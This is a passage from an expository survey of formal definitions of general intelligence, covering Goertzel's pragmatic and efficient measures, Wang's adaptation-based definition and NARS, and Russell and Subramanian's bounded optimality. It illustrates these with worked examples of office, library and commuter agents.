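Legg and Hutter's total can never exceed 1, but Goertzel's sums can be infinite. If people can sensibly judge a goal over a day, a week or any longer period, the sum counts that goal once for each interval and may grow without limit. Goertzel and colleagues limit the definitions to cases where the sums converge, and call the question of when they do "a complex matter".

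### Three agents in an office

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its back office, which has a weight ν of 0.8, and its front desk, which has a weight of 0.2. The back office's goals are sorting the mail, with a weight γ of 0.625, and booking travel, with 0.375. The front desk's only goal is settling complaints. Multiplying ν by γ gives mail a weight of 0.5, travel 0.3 and complaints 0.2. Each goal has one natural interval, a working day, and achievement runs from 0 to 1.

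The company considers three agents. A mail sorter scores 0.9 on mail and 0 on everything else, and costs 1 unit a day in any context. An all-rounder scores 0.6 on every task and costs 4 units a day. A simple automatic responder sends everyone the same polite message, which is occasionally all that somebody wanted, so it scores 0.05 on every task and costs 0.01 units a day.

| Agent | Achievement (mail, travel, complaints) | Cost | Pragmatic score | Efficient score | Breadth |
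|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail sorter | 0.9, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 bits |
| All-rounder | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.49 bits |
| Automatic reply | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.49 bits |

The mail sorter's pragmatic score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the all-rounder's is 0.6, since it achieves 0.6 in every context. Dividing by resources used reverses their order, because the all-rounder uses four times the resources for only a third more achievement. The mail sorter has no breadth, since all its achievement comes from one context. The all-rounder does equally well in every context, so each context's share of its achievement equals that context's weight. Its breadth is the entropy of those weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), which is about 1.49 bits.

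The automatic reply is useless in an office, yet it has by far the highest efficient score and as much breadth as the all-rounder. Goertzel and colleagues anticipated that a system could be broad by being "roughly equally dumb in all contexts", because breadth is largely independent of the other two measures. They rely on the efficient score to exclude such systems, but it fails to exclude the automatic reply. If general AI, as the counterpart of narrow AI, means high efficiency and high breadth, the automatic reply is the best example in the table.

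### How far the priors decide the ranking

Another company gets mostly mail, so its weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The mail sorter now has a pragmatic score of 0.72, against 0.60 for the all-rounder, and it leads whenever mail's weight is above two thirds. Neither agent has changed, so someone could make the mail sorter win just by choosing the weights.

Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, since Leike and Hutter showed that a rigged reference machine can give an agent almost any score. One could therefore object that the pragmatic measure adds nothing, because choosing the machine is already a way to favour some environments. Goertzel and colleagues reply that the two are not equivalent in general, because weights based on program length shrink exponentially, while ν may shrink at some other rate. They leave the details to further mathematical work. The difference in transparency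 seems more important in practice. Anyone who publishes ν and γ has declared which tasks count, so a critic can dispute the weights and recalculate the scores, whereas very few people could tell which tasks a universal Turing machine favours by inspecting it.

Stating the choice openly doesn't make it less arbitrary, as Goertzel has acknowledged. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe say the whole approach has a weakness, which is that the result always depends on who defines the measure of complexity. They accept that the choice makes little difference "in the large", but real intelligence always works at a medium scale, where it does matter. They also suggest that much of intelligence may consist in finding the right language to describe the world. Once somebody has fixed the language and the measure, the rest is calculation. If so, whoever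 specifies ν and γ has already done some of the work that the score is supposed to measure.

This is a serious worry for open-ended tasks. It seems less damaging in the office, because the company knows roughly what work comes in, and an assistant is no less competent because somebody else listed its duties. But whoever writes the goal function for complaints still has to define what counts as a settled complaint, and that may take more judgement than sorting the mail.

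Goertzel and colleagues expect AIXI's pragmatic score to approach the maximum as its history grows, under fairly broad conditions, because it can learn from experience which environments and goals it faces. The conditions cannot be too broad, since AIXI with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors may never try the action that would teach it something. Even when AIXI does learn, it needs time. If early rewards count for much more than later ones, it may do far worse than an agent whose designers already knew ν, γ and τ. High universal intelligence therefore does not guarantee high pragmatic intelligence, and Goertzel and colleagues suspect that agents with limited resources generally have to trade one for the other.

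### Dividing by cost

The automatic reply scores best on efficiency because Goertzel's formula divides achievement by the computing resources used and sets no minimum for achievement. Halving an agent's resource use doubles its score, however little it achieves. If its resource use were 0.0001, the automatic reply would score 500.

The formula also combines the averages wrongly. For each context, it multiplies the agent's average reward by its average of 1/Q, which is correct only if reward and Q are independent. They rarely are, because hard cases tend to take longer and earn less reward.

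Suppose one travel program gives up after 1 unit of work on half its bookings and gets a reward of 0, and works for 10 units on each of the others and gets a reward of 1. Its average reward is 0.5 and its average of 1/Q is 0.55, so its efficient score is 0.275. But its actual reward per unit of work is 0 on half the bookings and 0.1 on the rest, an average of 0.05. A second program gets a reward of 1 after 1 unit of work on half its bookings, and a reward of 0 after 10 units on each of the others. Its actual average is 0.5, ten times as high, but its efficient score is also 0.275. To fix this, the formula should use the joint probability of reward and work instead of treating them separately.

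Combining all resources into one number is also a problem because the ranking of two programs can depend on how the resources are weighted. Suppose two programs achieve the same, but one uses 1 hour and 9 gigabytes while the other uses 5 hours and 1 gigabyte. If an hour counts the same as a gigabyte, the second uses less in total (6 units against 10). If an hour counts as three gigabytes, the first uses less (12 against 16). Goertzel combines the resources "for simplicity" and does not suggest how to weight them.

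In the 2021 restatement, Goertzel mentions an alternative to the ratio, which is to treat time, memory and energy as quantities to minimise and balance them against the agent's other goals without combining everything into one number. Agents are then compared on achievement and resource use instead of by environment, and only the Pareto-optimal ones stay in contention. This removes the absurd result that the automatic reply is best, but it does not produce a single winner. The all-rounder achieves most, the automatic reply uses the fewest resources, and the mail sorter is between them on both measures, so all three remain. A fourth agent that achieved 0.40 with a resource use of 2 would drop out, because the mail sorter achieves more and uses less.

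A company can settle the matter by setting a limit on resources. With a limit of half a unit, it can run only the automatic reply. With 1 unit, the mail sorter is the best choice, and with 4, the all-rounder. This is close to bounded optimality, which means finding the best program that a given machine can run. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) cites Goertzel for related ideas. Setting a limit avoids the trouble with ratios, but the ranking then holds only for that limit. This seems reasonable, since buyers don't choose systems by their intelligence per unit of memory.

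By 2021 Goertzel had become doubtful about single-number measures of any kind. He writes that people should not think of real general intelligences as maximisers of one utility function, or build them that way, and he lists joy, growth and choice as quantities to track alongside goal achievement. He defines all three in terms of patterns. Joy, for example, consists of patterns that persist over time. On this view, the pragmatic measure covers one aspect of intelligence, skill at achieving goals.

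### What breadth measures

Breadth is the measure that bears most directly on the word "general". One weakness, which Goertzel and colleagues admit, is that it ignores dependencies between contexts. Suppose the company splits mail into five separate tasks (letters, parcels, invoices, magazines and advertisements), each with a weight of 0.1. The mail sorter handles all five equally well, so its breadth rises from 0 to 2.32 bits, while the all-rounder's rises from 1.49 to 2.65. This nearly closes what looked like a gap between narrow and general AI, although only the company's list has changed. Similarly, a chess program becomes broad if every opening counts as a separate context.

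Fixing this would require a rule for when two contexts count as one. A natural test is whether learning one helps with the other, but this test requires facts about how agents learn, which the formula does not contain.

An agent that performs equally well on every task does not get the highest breadth either. With the original three tasks, such an agent gets 1.49 bits. An agent that achieves 0.36 on mail, 0.6 on travel and 0.9 on complaints at equal cost gets the maximum of 1.58, because its lower performance on the more common tasks exactly offsets their larger weights.

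Resource use also affects breadth. An agent that achieves 0.6 on every task, but uses 1 unit of resources for mail and 100 for each of the others, has a breadth of only 0.09 bits, almost as low as the mail sorter's. People may be a little like this if Pennachin and Goertzel are right that human intelligence is general "in principle" but must use slow methods for unfamiliar problems. Someone who thinks slow answers should count as much as fast ones can leave Q out of the definition. Goertzel and colleagues mention that option but suspect that including Q is more promising.

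### A prior for agents that talk and point

All three measures need values for ν and γ. The most direct way to find them is to follow a person for a year, note every task, and use the frequencies as weights. But a task that never came up that year would get no weight, even though "general" was supposed to capture the ability to handle new kinds of problems. A rule that also assigns weights to contexts nobody has met yet would avoid this problem.

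Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposed such a rule, the embodied communication prior. Like Legg and Hutter, he gives simpler goals and environments more weight, but he measures simplicity by how easily agents with bodies can communicate them to one another in a shared world. For example, "Pass me the red cup" has very high Kolmogorov complexity if a program has to specify the kitchen, the light and the hand, but one person in the kitchen can communicate it to another by pointing.

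Goertzel and colleagues list five kinds of communication: using language, pointing at something, demonstrating an action for another agent to imitate, making a picture or sound that resembles something, and showing one's own goal. They write that the probability of a goal or environment is "proportional to the difficulty" of describing it. They must have meant the opposite, because elsewhere in the book the weight depends on how easy the goal or environment is to describe.

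They draw conclusions from this prior about how a mind should be organised. General statements are easiest to put into words, while complicated procedures, such as tying a knot, are easiest to demonstrate. Each kind of communication thus corresponds to a kind of knowledge: declarative, procedural, sensory, attentional (what deserves notice) or intentional (which goals to pursue). Goertzel and colleagues assume that these are natural categories, meaning that the items in each share many other properties that items outside it lack. If so, a mind with limited resources should do best with specialised methods for each kind of knowledge, and other methods for combining them.

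They call a system "cognitively complete" if it has a learning ability for every combination of a kind of knowledge, a type of learning (analysis or synthesis) and a type of interaction (one kind of knowledge alone, one kind supported by others, or a full mixture). Five kinds of knowledge give thirty combinations. They hypothesize that cognitive completeness is both necessary and sufficient for efficient general intelligence at the level of an adult human, but say their argument is very far from a rigorous proof.

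The claim of necessity is the bolder half of the hypothesis, since a single learning method that handled all five kinds of knowledge well enough would refute it. The list resembles the design of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, which also has separate memories for different kinds of knowledge. That resemblance is not strong support for the hypothesis, because the theory and the software come from the same people and, by Goertzel's account, from many of the same intuitions.

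The prior also favors some goals that are easy to communicate but rarely come up. "Find two whole numbers that multiply to give this one" takes ten words, so it should get a high weight even if the number has 200 digits. Goertzel and Monroe observe that most people are much better at seduction than at factoring large numbers. An agent that could factor any number would score much higher under this prior, though the ability would be of very little use in most people's lives. Multiplying ease of communication by an estimate of how often a goal arises would help, but it would bring back part of the counting that the prior was meant to replace.

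Besides communication, Goertzel and colleagues list "naive physics" as a feature of the human environment, meaning the rules of thumb about matter that people learn by handling things. For example, people know to press the knife harder for peanut butter than for jelly without solving the equations of fluid dynamics. The group also mentions symmetry and hierarchy, and suspects that the everyday world has a huge number of such properties, each of which an efficient mind must somehow reflect.

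Goertzel and colleagues accept that a sufficiently general system could in principle learn all this from data. They cite experiments by Benjamin Kuipers and others in which learning programs worked out some basics of space and time from experience. But they think learning everything this way would take vastly more computing power than building some of it in. They don't estimate how much more, which is the crucial question.

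### Matching minds to worlds

The correspondence between mind and world is a more abstract version of the same idea. *Mind-World Correspondence Principle* (2011), a post on Goertzel's blog, states informally that a mind working intelligently toward certain goals in a certain world needs a "nice" mapping from sequences of world-states to sequences of mind-states. The mapping is nice if it preserves parts, so that a world sequence made up of W1 followed by W2 maps to a mind sequence made up of M1 followed by M2.

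A commuter might walk to the bus stop and then take a bus. If the commuter thinks about the walk and the ride separately, they can reuse what they know about the ride on other journeys that end with the same bus, such as one that starts at the dentist's. They would have to learn the whole route again for every new starting point if they had memorised each journey as a single unit.

The formal version uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structure-preserving mappings. A functor is a mapping that preserves how steps combine into paths. Goertzel's principle is that, for a reasonably intelligent organism, the mapping from paths in the world to paths in the mind is a "goal-weighted approximate functor". The mapping may be inexact, and its accuracy matters most for paths that affect the organism's goals.

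The 2011 statement needs to assume limited resources, although it does not mention them. Without that limit, a gigantic table of precomputed answers could behave intelligently with no internal parts that match the parts of the world. The later version by Goertzel and Monroe excludes such a table because it applies only to complex systems with limited resources.

Goertzel's main example is hierarchy. Minds seem to be full of hierarchical structures, and he thinks this is probably because the world is full of hierarchical structures that matter for people's goals. One reader of the blog asked whether the hierarchical structure of the cortex might instead make people see the world as hierarchical. Studying human brains cannot settle this, because under both explanations the brain would be hierarchical and the world would look hierarchical to its owner. An experiment with artificial agents might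 settle it. If the principle is right, agents that learn in a world without hierarchy should develop less hierarchical structure, and hierarchical agents should lose their advantage there.

The principle suggests estimating the priors by working backwards from human minds. If successful minds reflect the worlds that shaped them, the structure of human minds is evidence about which contexts have mattered to people. This could help an engineer build a human-like machine, but it would be circular as a way of measuring human intelligence, because people would score well under priors derived from their own minds.

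### Estimating the score of a real agent

Even when the priors are known, nobody can test a person in every context that has some weight. Goertzel and colleagues therefore treat the score as describing what an agent would do if it faced each context in turn. They reject the alternative of adding up what the agent has achieved in life, because achievements also depend on luck and other people. Isolating the agent's own contribution would mean asking what would have happened without it, which is also a hypothetical question.

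Their procedure adds an observer, which they call an inference agent. The observer watches the real agent in its normal surroundings, with no official goals or rewards, and builds a model that predicts the agent's actions. The examiner then works out how the model would perform in all the weighted contexts. The model's score is the agent's "inferred pragmatic general intelligence".

Different observers build different models, so the definition needs a rule for choosing one. The rule multiplies each observer's prior weight by the observer's average success at predicting various agents, counting agents similar to the one under study more heavily. It then uses the model built by the observer with the highest result. Goertzel and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by writing each agent as a program and counting the edits needed to turn one program into another. This makes the procedure hard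 to apply to a person or an animal, because nobody has their program. An examiner who did have the program could run it directly and would have little need for an observer.

A deeper difficulty is that an agent's past behaviour may not show what it would do in other environments. Suppose two commuters live in the city where the bicycle is best on dry days. One follows the fixed rule "bicycle when dry, bus when wet". The other keeps count of late arrivals and long ago settled on the same choices. Someone who watched them for a year might see no difference. In the hilly city, the fixed rule would do badly, while the commuter who keeps count would soon switch to the bus. The observer's model has to favour one explanation, and if behaviour gives no clue, the choice depends entirely on prior assumptions. Observing the agent in more varied environments would help, and so would examining its internal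 workings.

Goertzel and colleagues call their procedure "a bit messy" and leave parts of it semi-formal, including what it means to output a prediction of another agent's behaviour. Nobody seems to have carried it out, or to have published a pragmatic score obtained in any other way for a real person, animal or program. *A pragmatic metric for Artificial General Intelligence* (lorepieri, 2022) introduces a "PGI index" (pragmatic general intelligence) as a new heuristic definition, which does not estimate Goertzel's sums.

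The theory behind the measures has not advanced much further. In a 2011 blog post, *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that his papers on the subject contained a fair amount of formalism but "no deep, interesting theorems", and that he had not derived OpenCog's design from them. He guessed that a year of concentrated work could convincingly connect the theory to the engineering, but he was spending perhaps 5% of his time on such theory. Two years later, the book still listed the real-world distributions over environments, goals and costs as work to be done. The 2021 restatement repeats the formulas without specifying those distributions.

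## Intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Goertzel's formulas lower an agent's score for using more computing power, whereas Wang holds that an agent needs intelligence only because it is short of computing power and knowledge. He reached this view by asking where ordinary computing fails. In ordinary computing, a programmer defines a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) for the mapping, and runs it.

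This can fail at each step. Nobody can define "choose a good career" as a mapping. Whether any given program will ever stop running is a well-defined question, but no algorithm answers it for every program. An algorithm could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but no computer could finish running it. People still choose careers, debug programs and play chess tolerably well, and Wang takes that ability to be intelligence.

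### What the definition demands

Wang breaks "insufficient knowledge and resources" down into three conditions. The system is finite, so its speed and memory stay roughly constant and it has to manage them itself. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive while it is busy and an answer loses value the longer it takes. It is also open to any content it can take in, including tasks beyond its present skills and information that contradicts its beliefs.

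To adapt, the system must also draw conclusions that go beyond its evidence, because past experience never guarantees what will happen next. It must also organise itself, revising its own beliefs and skills as it gains experience.

"Insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are always sufficient because it accepts only sums it can do. Wang makes this point against Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the theory that people make reasonable choices with limited information and time. A system could satisfy Simon's theory by refusing every difficult task, but Wang's openness condition rules that out.

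Wang designed NARS to meet all these demands. It has fixed rules of inference but no fixed procedure for any type of problem. When a question arrives, NARS selects some beliefs that seem relevant, applies a rule to them, and repeats this for as long as the question's priority is high enough to receive computing time. Beliefs and priorities keep changing, so the same question may get a different answer the next day.

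Each belief in NARS has a frequency and a confidence. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. The confidence is w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence and the 1 is an adjustable setting. A belief supported by its only observation has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. A belief supported by 90 of 100 observations has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.99. The second belief has more exceptions but is much harder to overturn, which a single probability would not show.

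### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a library with 1,000 books installs two programs that direct readers to the shelves. One looks up each title in a table that a librarian typed in. The other learned the locations from readers' reports and keeps revising them. In March, both give the right shelf for the same 950 books. Judged by results, the programs are equal so far, but by Wang's definition the second is already intelligent and the first is not.

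In April, builders move a bay of 200 books upstairs. Both programs had the correct location for 190 of them, so the table is now correct for only 760 books until someone retypes it. The learning program also misdirects the first few readers, but after they report back, it predicts that the whole bay has moved, and its accuracy recovers.

The guess could also have been wrong. A librarian might have taken only four of those books upstairs for an exhibition. If both programs had those four right, the table would still be right about 946 books, while the learning program would send readers upstairs for the whole bay and be right about only 764. Wang would still call its guess adaptive, because for him adaptation is the attempt, and he judges it by the experience the system had at the time, not by what happens afterwards.

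Wang considers intelligence worth having when the world changes, but slowly enough that past experience still helps. The table would be enough if the library never moved its books, and neither program would be much use if someone reshuffled the shelves every night.

A much larger table could imitate the learning program by listing an answer for every possible sequence of reports. If each day brought one of ten possible reports, the table would need 10^80 entries for day 80 alone, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Thórisson's *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020) makes the same point about an hour's walk through a city, which involves far too many interacting variables for anyone to work out every case beforehand. Legg and Hutter were willing to call a table intelligent if it matched an adaptive system everywhere, but no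 finite machine could hold such a table. Real machines that work differently will usually produce different results once their surroundings change.

### Five things to copy from the mind

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang argues that every definition of AI selects some aspect of the human mind for a computer to reproduce. He describes a person or a computer by its percepts P (everything it has taken in), its internal states S and its actions A, and classifies definitions by which of these must be similar between the person and the computer. In the table, capital letters stand for a whole history and small letters for a single moment. The examples come from the 2026 update of Wang's online introduction.

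| What to copy | What must be similar | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the cortex |
| Behaviour | P and A | The Turing test, ChatGPT |
| Capability | One problem p and its solution a | The quiz program Watson, the Go program AlphaGo |
| Function | The rule f in a = f(p) | Soar, an architecture that combines several mental functions |
| Principle | The rule F in A = F(P) | AIXI, NARS |

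Five teams might each try to build an artificial doctor in a different way. The structure team studies neurons, and succeeds if its model goes through the same states as a doctor's brain. The behaviour team trains a program on records of consultations, and has to reproduce doctors' mistakes as well as their skill. The capability team cares only about correct diagnoses and is willing to use brute-force search. The function team builds separate modules for perception, memory and planning, then struggles to connect them because each rests on different assumptions. The principle team builds a system with no medical knowledge and has it learn medicine. A program that diagnosed every disease perfectly would satisfy the capability team, but it would fail as a copy of behaviour because no doctor is always right.

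Wang therefore compares the approaches to views of Mount Lu in a Chinese poem, where the mountain looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. Because such views can't be added together to form the mountain, he rejects the popular idea that the approaches are parts of one whole, like the blind men's reports of an elephant.

Wang objects to defining AI by capability. If AI means solving problems that only humans can solve, a problem stops counting as AI as soon as a program solves it. Thórisson thinks Wang's definition explains this "AI effect", because conventional programs never had the central feature of intelligence and people were right to stop calling them intelligent once the novelty wore off.

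The typology classifies research aims better than systems. AIXI and NARS share a row although their creators disagree about what intelligence is. ChatGPT is listed under behaviour, which suits a program that imitates human text. But developers now also train language models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, which is closer to the capability category. Wang's online introduction also connects language models with the view that AGI means solving every problem humans can solve.

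The choice also affects whether "superintelligence" makes sense. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, Wang expects machines to overtake people, because the machines' set keeps growing. If intelligence is a principle, he sees no level above it. In his view, machines might then solve more problems than people, but they would remain comprehensible because they would follow a principle that people already understood. This last step is doubtful, since a teacher may understand how children learn and still be unable to follow a former pupil's discoveries in physics.

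### The commentaries of 2020

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's paper in 2019 and a set of commentaries on it in 2020. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that Wang had promised a definition of AI but defined only intelligence, and that this definition was really a theory of what intelligence is. The complaint is correct, but it matters little if "artificial" just means made by people, as Thórisson assumes.

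The definition's inexactness is a more serious problem, because exactness was one of Wang's own criteria. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, pointed out that "adapt to its environment" does not by itself require anything of a system's beliefs, actions or tasks. Readers need another two and a half pages to learn what the definition means. Wang had already conceded that no definition of intelligence can be completely formal, since the concept has to apply to real things, but this does not excuse a phrase so unclear on its own.

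Stone also defended a "big tent" in which researchers work from many definitions or none, and saw no need for a separate term "AGI". Wang had also written that no working definition is the correct one and that researchers may choose their own. But Stone believes the result is one varied field, while Wang sees several fields that share a name for historical reasons.

Thórisson, one of the three editors of the commentaries, called Wang's definition the most important so far but found "adaptation" too loose, because sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by evolution. He proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the system or somebody else can impose arbitrary conditions on the adaptation, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Wang had already excluded evolution by requiring the change to happen within one system's lifetime and to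 depend on its experience. But under Thórisson's amendment, a system that learned constantly but could never take on a new goal would no longer qualify.

Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, instead took up the AI pioneer McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". For Sutton, whether a system has goals depends on how an observer views it. Someone who uses a thermostat, for example, may see it as trying to keep a room warm.

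Crosby and Shevlin (2020) offered two counterexamples to this definition in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. A "resilient expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. They modelled it on the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of its own movements. A "fragile genius" does one impressive thing but copes badly with everything else, like a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably get fed or dressed. They wanted the definition to give task success a somewhat larger role while keeping insufficient knowledge and time as its unifying theme.

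The composer is a weaker counterexample to Wang's definition than the bee. No known procedure exists for writing a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge and handles it brilliantly, though only in music. Bees learn landmarks, which counts as adaptation, but evolution supplied much of the rest of their navigational system, and Wang classes inherited skill as instinct. Someone who finds the whole system intelligent will disagree with where he separates intelligence from instinct.

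### Whether performance is all that matters

One argument for Crosby and Shevlin's request goes further than they did. People judge intelligence by what someone can do, so if two systems do equally well, neither is more intelligent. A definition should therefore mention only achievement, and adaptation is just one way to achieve things.

Wang agrees that people judge one another by the problems they solve. He says this works because humans start with similar innate abilities, so whoever solves more problems has probably learned better. The same inference fails for computers, which don't start out alike. Engineers can build a program that does well on an IQ test but can't do or learn anything else, so its score isn't evidence of learning. Wang adds that people don't consider it intelligent to try every possibility, even when that always works. This is less convincing, because plenty of people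 did call Deep Blue intelligent.

The claim about equal performance depends on which tasks count. The two library programs performed equally well on every question asked in March, but not in April. If "equally well" covers every situation that could arise, the claim is easier to defend, but no finite table can meet that standard.

Someone who defines intelligence by performance can accept all this and count only performance on tasks for which nobody prepared the system. Chollet's measure, which compares the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience it needed, takes this approach. It captures most of what Wang wants without requiring anyone to examine how the system works internally.

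It is still disputed whether a failed attempt to adapt can count as intelligent. Wang seems right that a single failure doesn't rule out intelligence, since a doctor who prescribes the best drug on the evidence isn't stupid if the patient turns out to have an unknown allergy. But a system whose adjustments made things worse in every environment wouldn't really be intelligent. Wang also relies on results when he compares systems. He calls one system more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently, and nobody can judge efficiency without checking whether the adaptation worked.

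*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) keeps Wang's emphasis on adaptation but makes success part of it. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes all the tasks the other does and some more. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as a robot that can cook and drive and one that can cook and sew. Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that comparison is more fundamental than measurement and need not cover every pair.

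*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) looks for a consensus by defining general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources "according to certain principles". Everything still in dispute falls under that last phrase, so people can accept the definition and still disagree about what the principles are.

### Whether language models adapt

A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. This looks like the unchanging ability that Wang treats as the opposite of intelligence. But a model can still learn within a conversation. If a user explains an invented card game, plays a round and corrects a mistake, the model can play better in the next round.

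If mostly fixed rules of inference do not disqualify NARS, fixed weights alone cannot disqualify a model that uses the conversation as its memory. NARS's rules operate on a memory that holds what it has learned, and the model's weights likewise turn the conversation so far into each new word. One could object that the model is still doing ordinary computation because its weights stay the same, but that objection would also apply to NARS.

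NARS can revise more of its knowledge and skills than a language model can, because it keeps nearly all of them in the part that changes. A language model keeps most of its own in its weights, which stay fixed during use. If a reader tells a library's language-model assistant that a bay of shelves has moved upstairs, the assistant can use this only until the conversation ends. The next reader starts a new conversation and gets the old location.

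This adaptation does not last, but it would be odd to say that it doesn't count at all. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still scored normally on IQ tests. A definition under which he was not intelligent would be too far from ordinary usage.

Memory files make the learning last longer. Bennett notes that additional software around a neural network can give it a persistent memory, and many assistants now save notes that they read in later conversations. How far this meets Wang's conditions depends on whether the assistant manages the notes itself. An assistant is managing finite resources if it decides what to record, what to delete when space runs out and which of two conflicting notes to trust. If a conventional program just stores everything and pastes in the latest page, its programmers have made those decisions. Notes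 are also better for storing facts, such as "Bay 12 is upstairs", than skills such as reading bad handwriting, which can't be written down in a sentence.

Continued training can improve a model's skills by changing its weights. Developers usually train in batches, with data from many sources, and then release a new version. Training changes a model in response to data, unlike evolution, which Wang excludes from intelligence because its variations arise independently of experience, but it does not happen in real time. If the assistant misdirects a reader today, its weights stay the same until the next release, which may not include the correction.

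Training each assistant continually on its own experience would come closest to what Wang describes. One obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones. In 2020, Crosby and Shevlin described research on continual learning as still at an early stage. In 2025, Bennett wrote that the current bottlenecks were the amounts of data and energy that learning requires, both of which are resources in Wang's sense.

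So an assistant that learns in conversation and manages its own notes meets the definition to some degree, but the weights alone do not. Measuring that degree would take a test that lasts as long as the assistant's normal use. An examiner could move a bay of books, contradict an old note, interrupt one task with a more urgent one and let the memory fill up, then check weeks later what the assistant had kept. A single success would prove little, and Wang warns in his online introduction that people often credit an AGI system with a capability after seeing only one instance of it.

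## Agents that are part of their world and run on limited machines

Wang requires an intelligent system to work in real time on a finite machine but gives no formula for how well a system does this. Legg and Hutter's formula sets no limit on the agent's computing time. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

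Real agents are part of their world. Thinking takes time and energy, and a commuter who thinks too long misses the bus. The world can also harm an agent, as when a bus hits the commuter. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or the computer it runs on.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed the problem of time in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* in 1995, before Hutter had defined AIXI. They used tournament chess to explain why the usual ideas of rationality fail. A perfectly rational player would make the best move at every instant, but working out the move takes time. A program that searches every line to the end would eventually choose correctly, but perhaps 10^50 times too late. Selecting only the most useful computations also takes time, and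 is often harder than the original problem.

Their solution is to look for the best program instead of the best move or the best deliberation, since programs are what designers control. M is a machine, and p(E) is the probability of meeting environment E. V(l, M, E) is the result that program l achieves in E when M runs it, including the effects of any delay. The bounded-optimal program is the l that gives the largest value of this sum, out of all the programs that M can run:

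Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

Such a program always exists on a machine with finite memory, because the machine can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes, which can hold 2^67,108,864 programs. At least one of these must have the best expected results against chess grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

They could find the best program for simpler machines, which choose among ready-made procedures with known running times and expected rewards. Their main example is a mail sorter that must handle each letter before the next one arrives. In a separate, abstract example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The table adds an exact procedure that is always right but takes a minute. An answer after the deadline earns nothing.

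| Procedure | Reward per second | 3-second deadline | 6-second deadline | 90-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough (2 s) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fair (5 s) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful (7 s) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Exact (60 s) | 0.017 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With three seconds available, the rough procedure beats exact calculation. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by 0.05, the careful procedure is best, scoring 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, while the exact one scores −2. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is optimal in both kinds of case. When the deadline is unpredictable, running several in order and using the best answer ready at the deadline can be better. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, the careful procedure has a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the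 rough one and then the fair one gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Goertzel's measure, which divides achievement by resources used, ranks the first three procedures equal and the exact one last, even when there are ninety seconds to spare. Bounded optimality does not reward leaving a machine idle, so the useless automatic reply that scored highest on efficiency in the office example would rank first here only if the machine or the deadline allowed nothing better.

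A ranking of programs that holds for only one machine and one deadline is of little use if either may change. Russell and Subramanian partly solve this with a program that runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this combined program does at least as well at any deadline as a program designed for that deadline on the original machine. After six seconds, the faster machine has done 24 seconds of the original machine's work. That is enough to finish the first four programs, which need 15 seconds in all, and the fourth gets 8 seconds, more than a six-second program would have had. The combined program still needs a signal that the deadline has arrived, or a target that determines when it stops.

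Bounded optimality is more a standard for design than a definition of intelligence. The best program for a thermostat's chip is bounded-optimal in a house, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Generality has to come from the range of environments in the sum, and someone has to choose their probabilities. Orseau and Ring note that weights like Legg and Hutter's would fit, but these would make the measure depend on a reference machine again. Russell and Subramanian admit that they built only very simple agents, and that strict optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from.

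Some recent proposals set a less demanding standard. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Herbert Simon's bounded rationality to today's AI agents, which behave correctly if their decisions are reasonable given what they know and can do. This standard is easier to apply, but two quite different decisions can both meet it. Other proposals count more of an agent's activities as using limited resources. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) includes the work of reading observations, choosing what to compute and updating beliefs, and *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) includes sensing, computing and acting.

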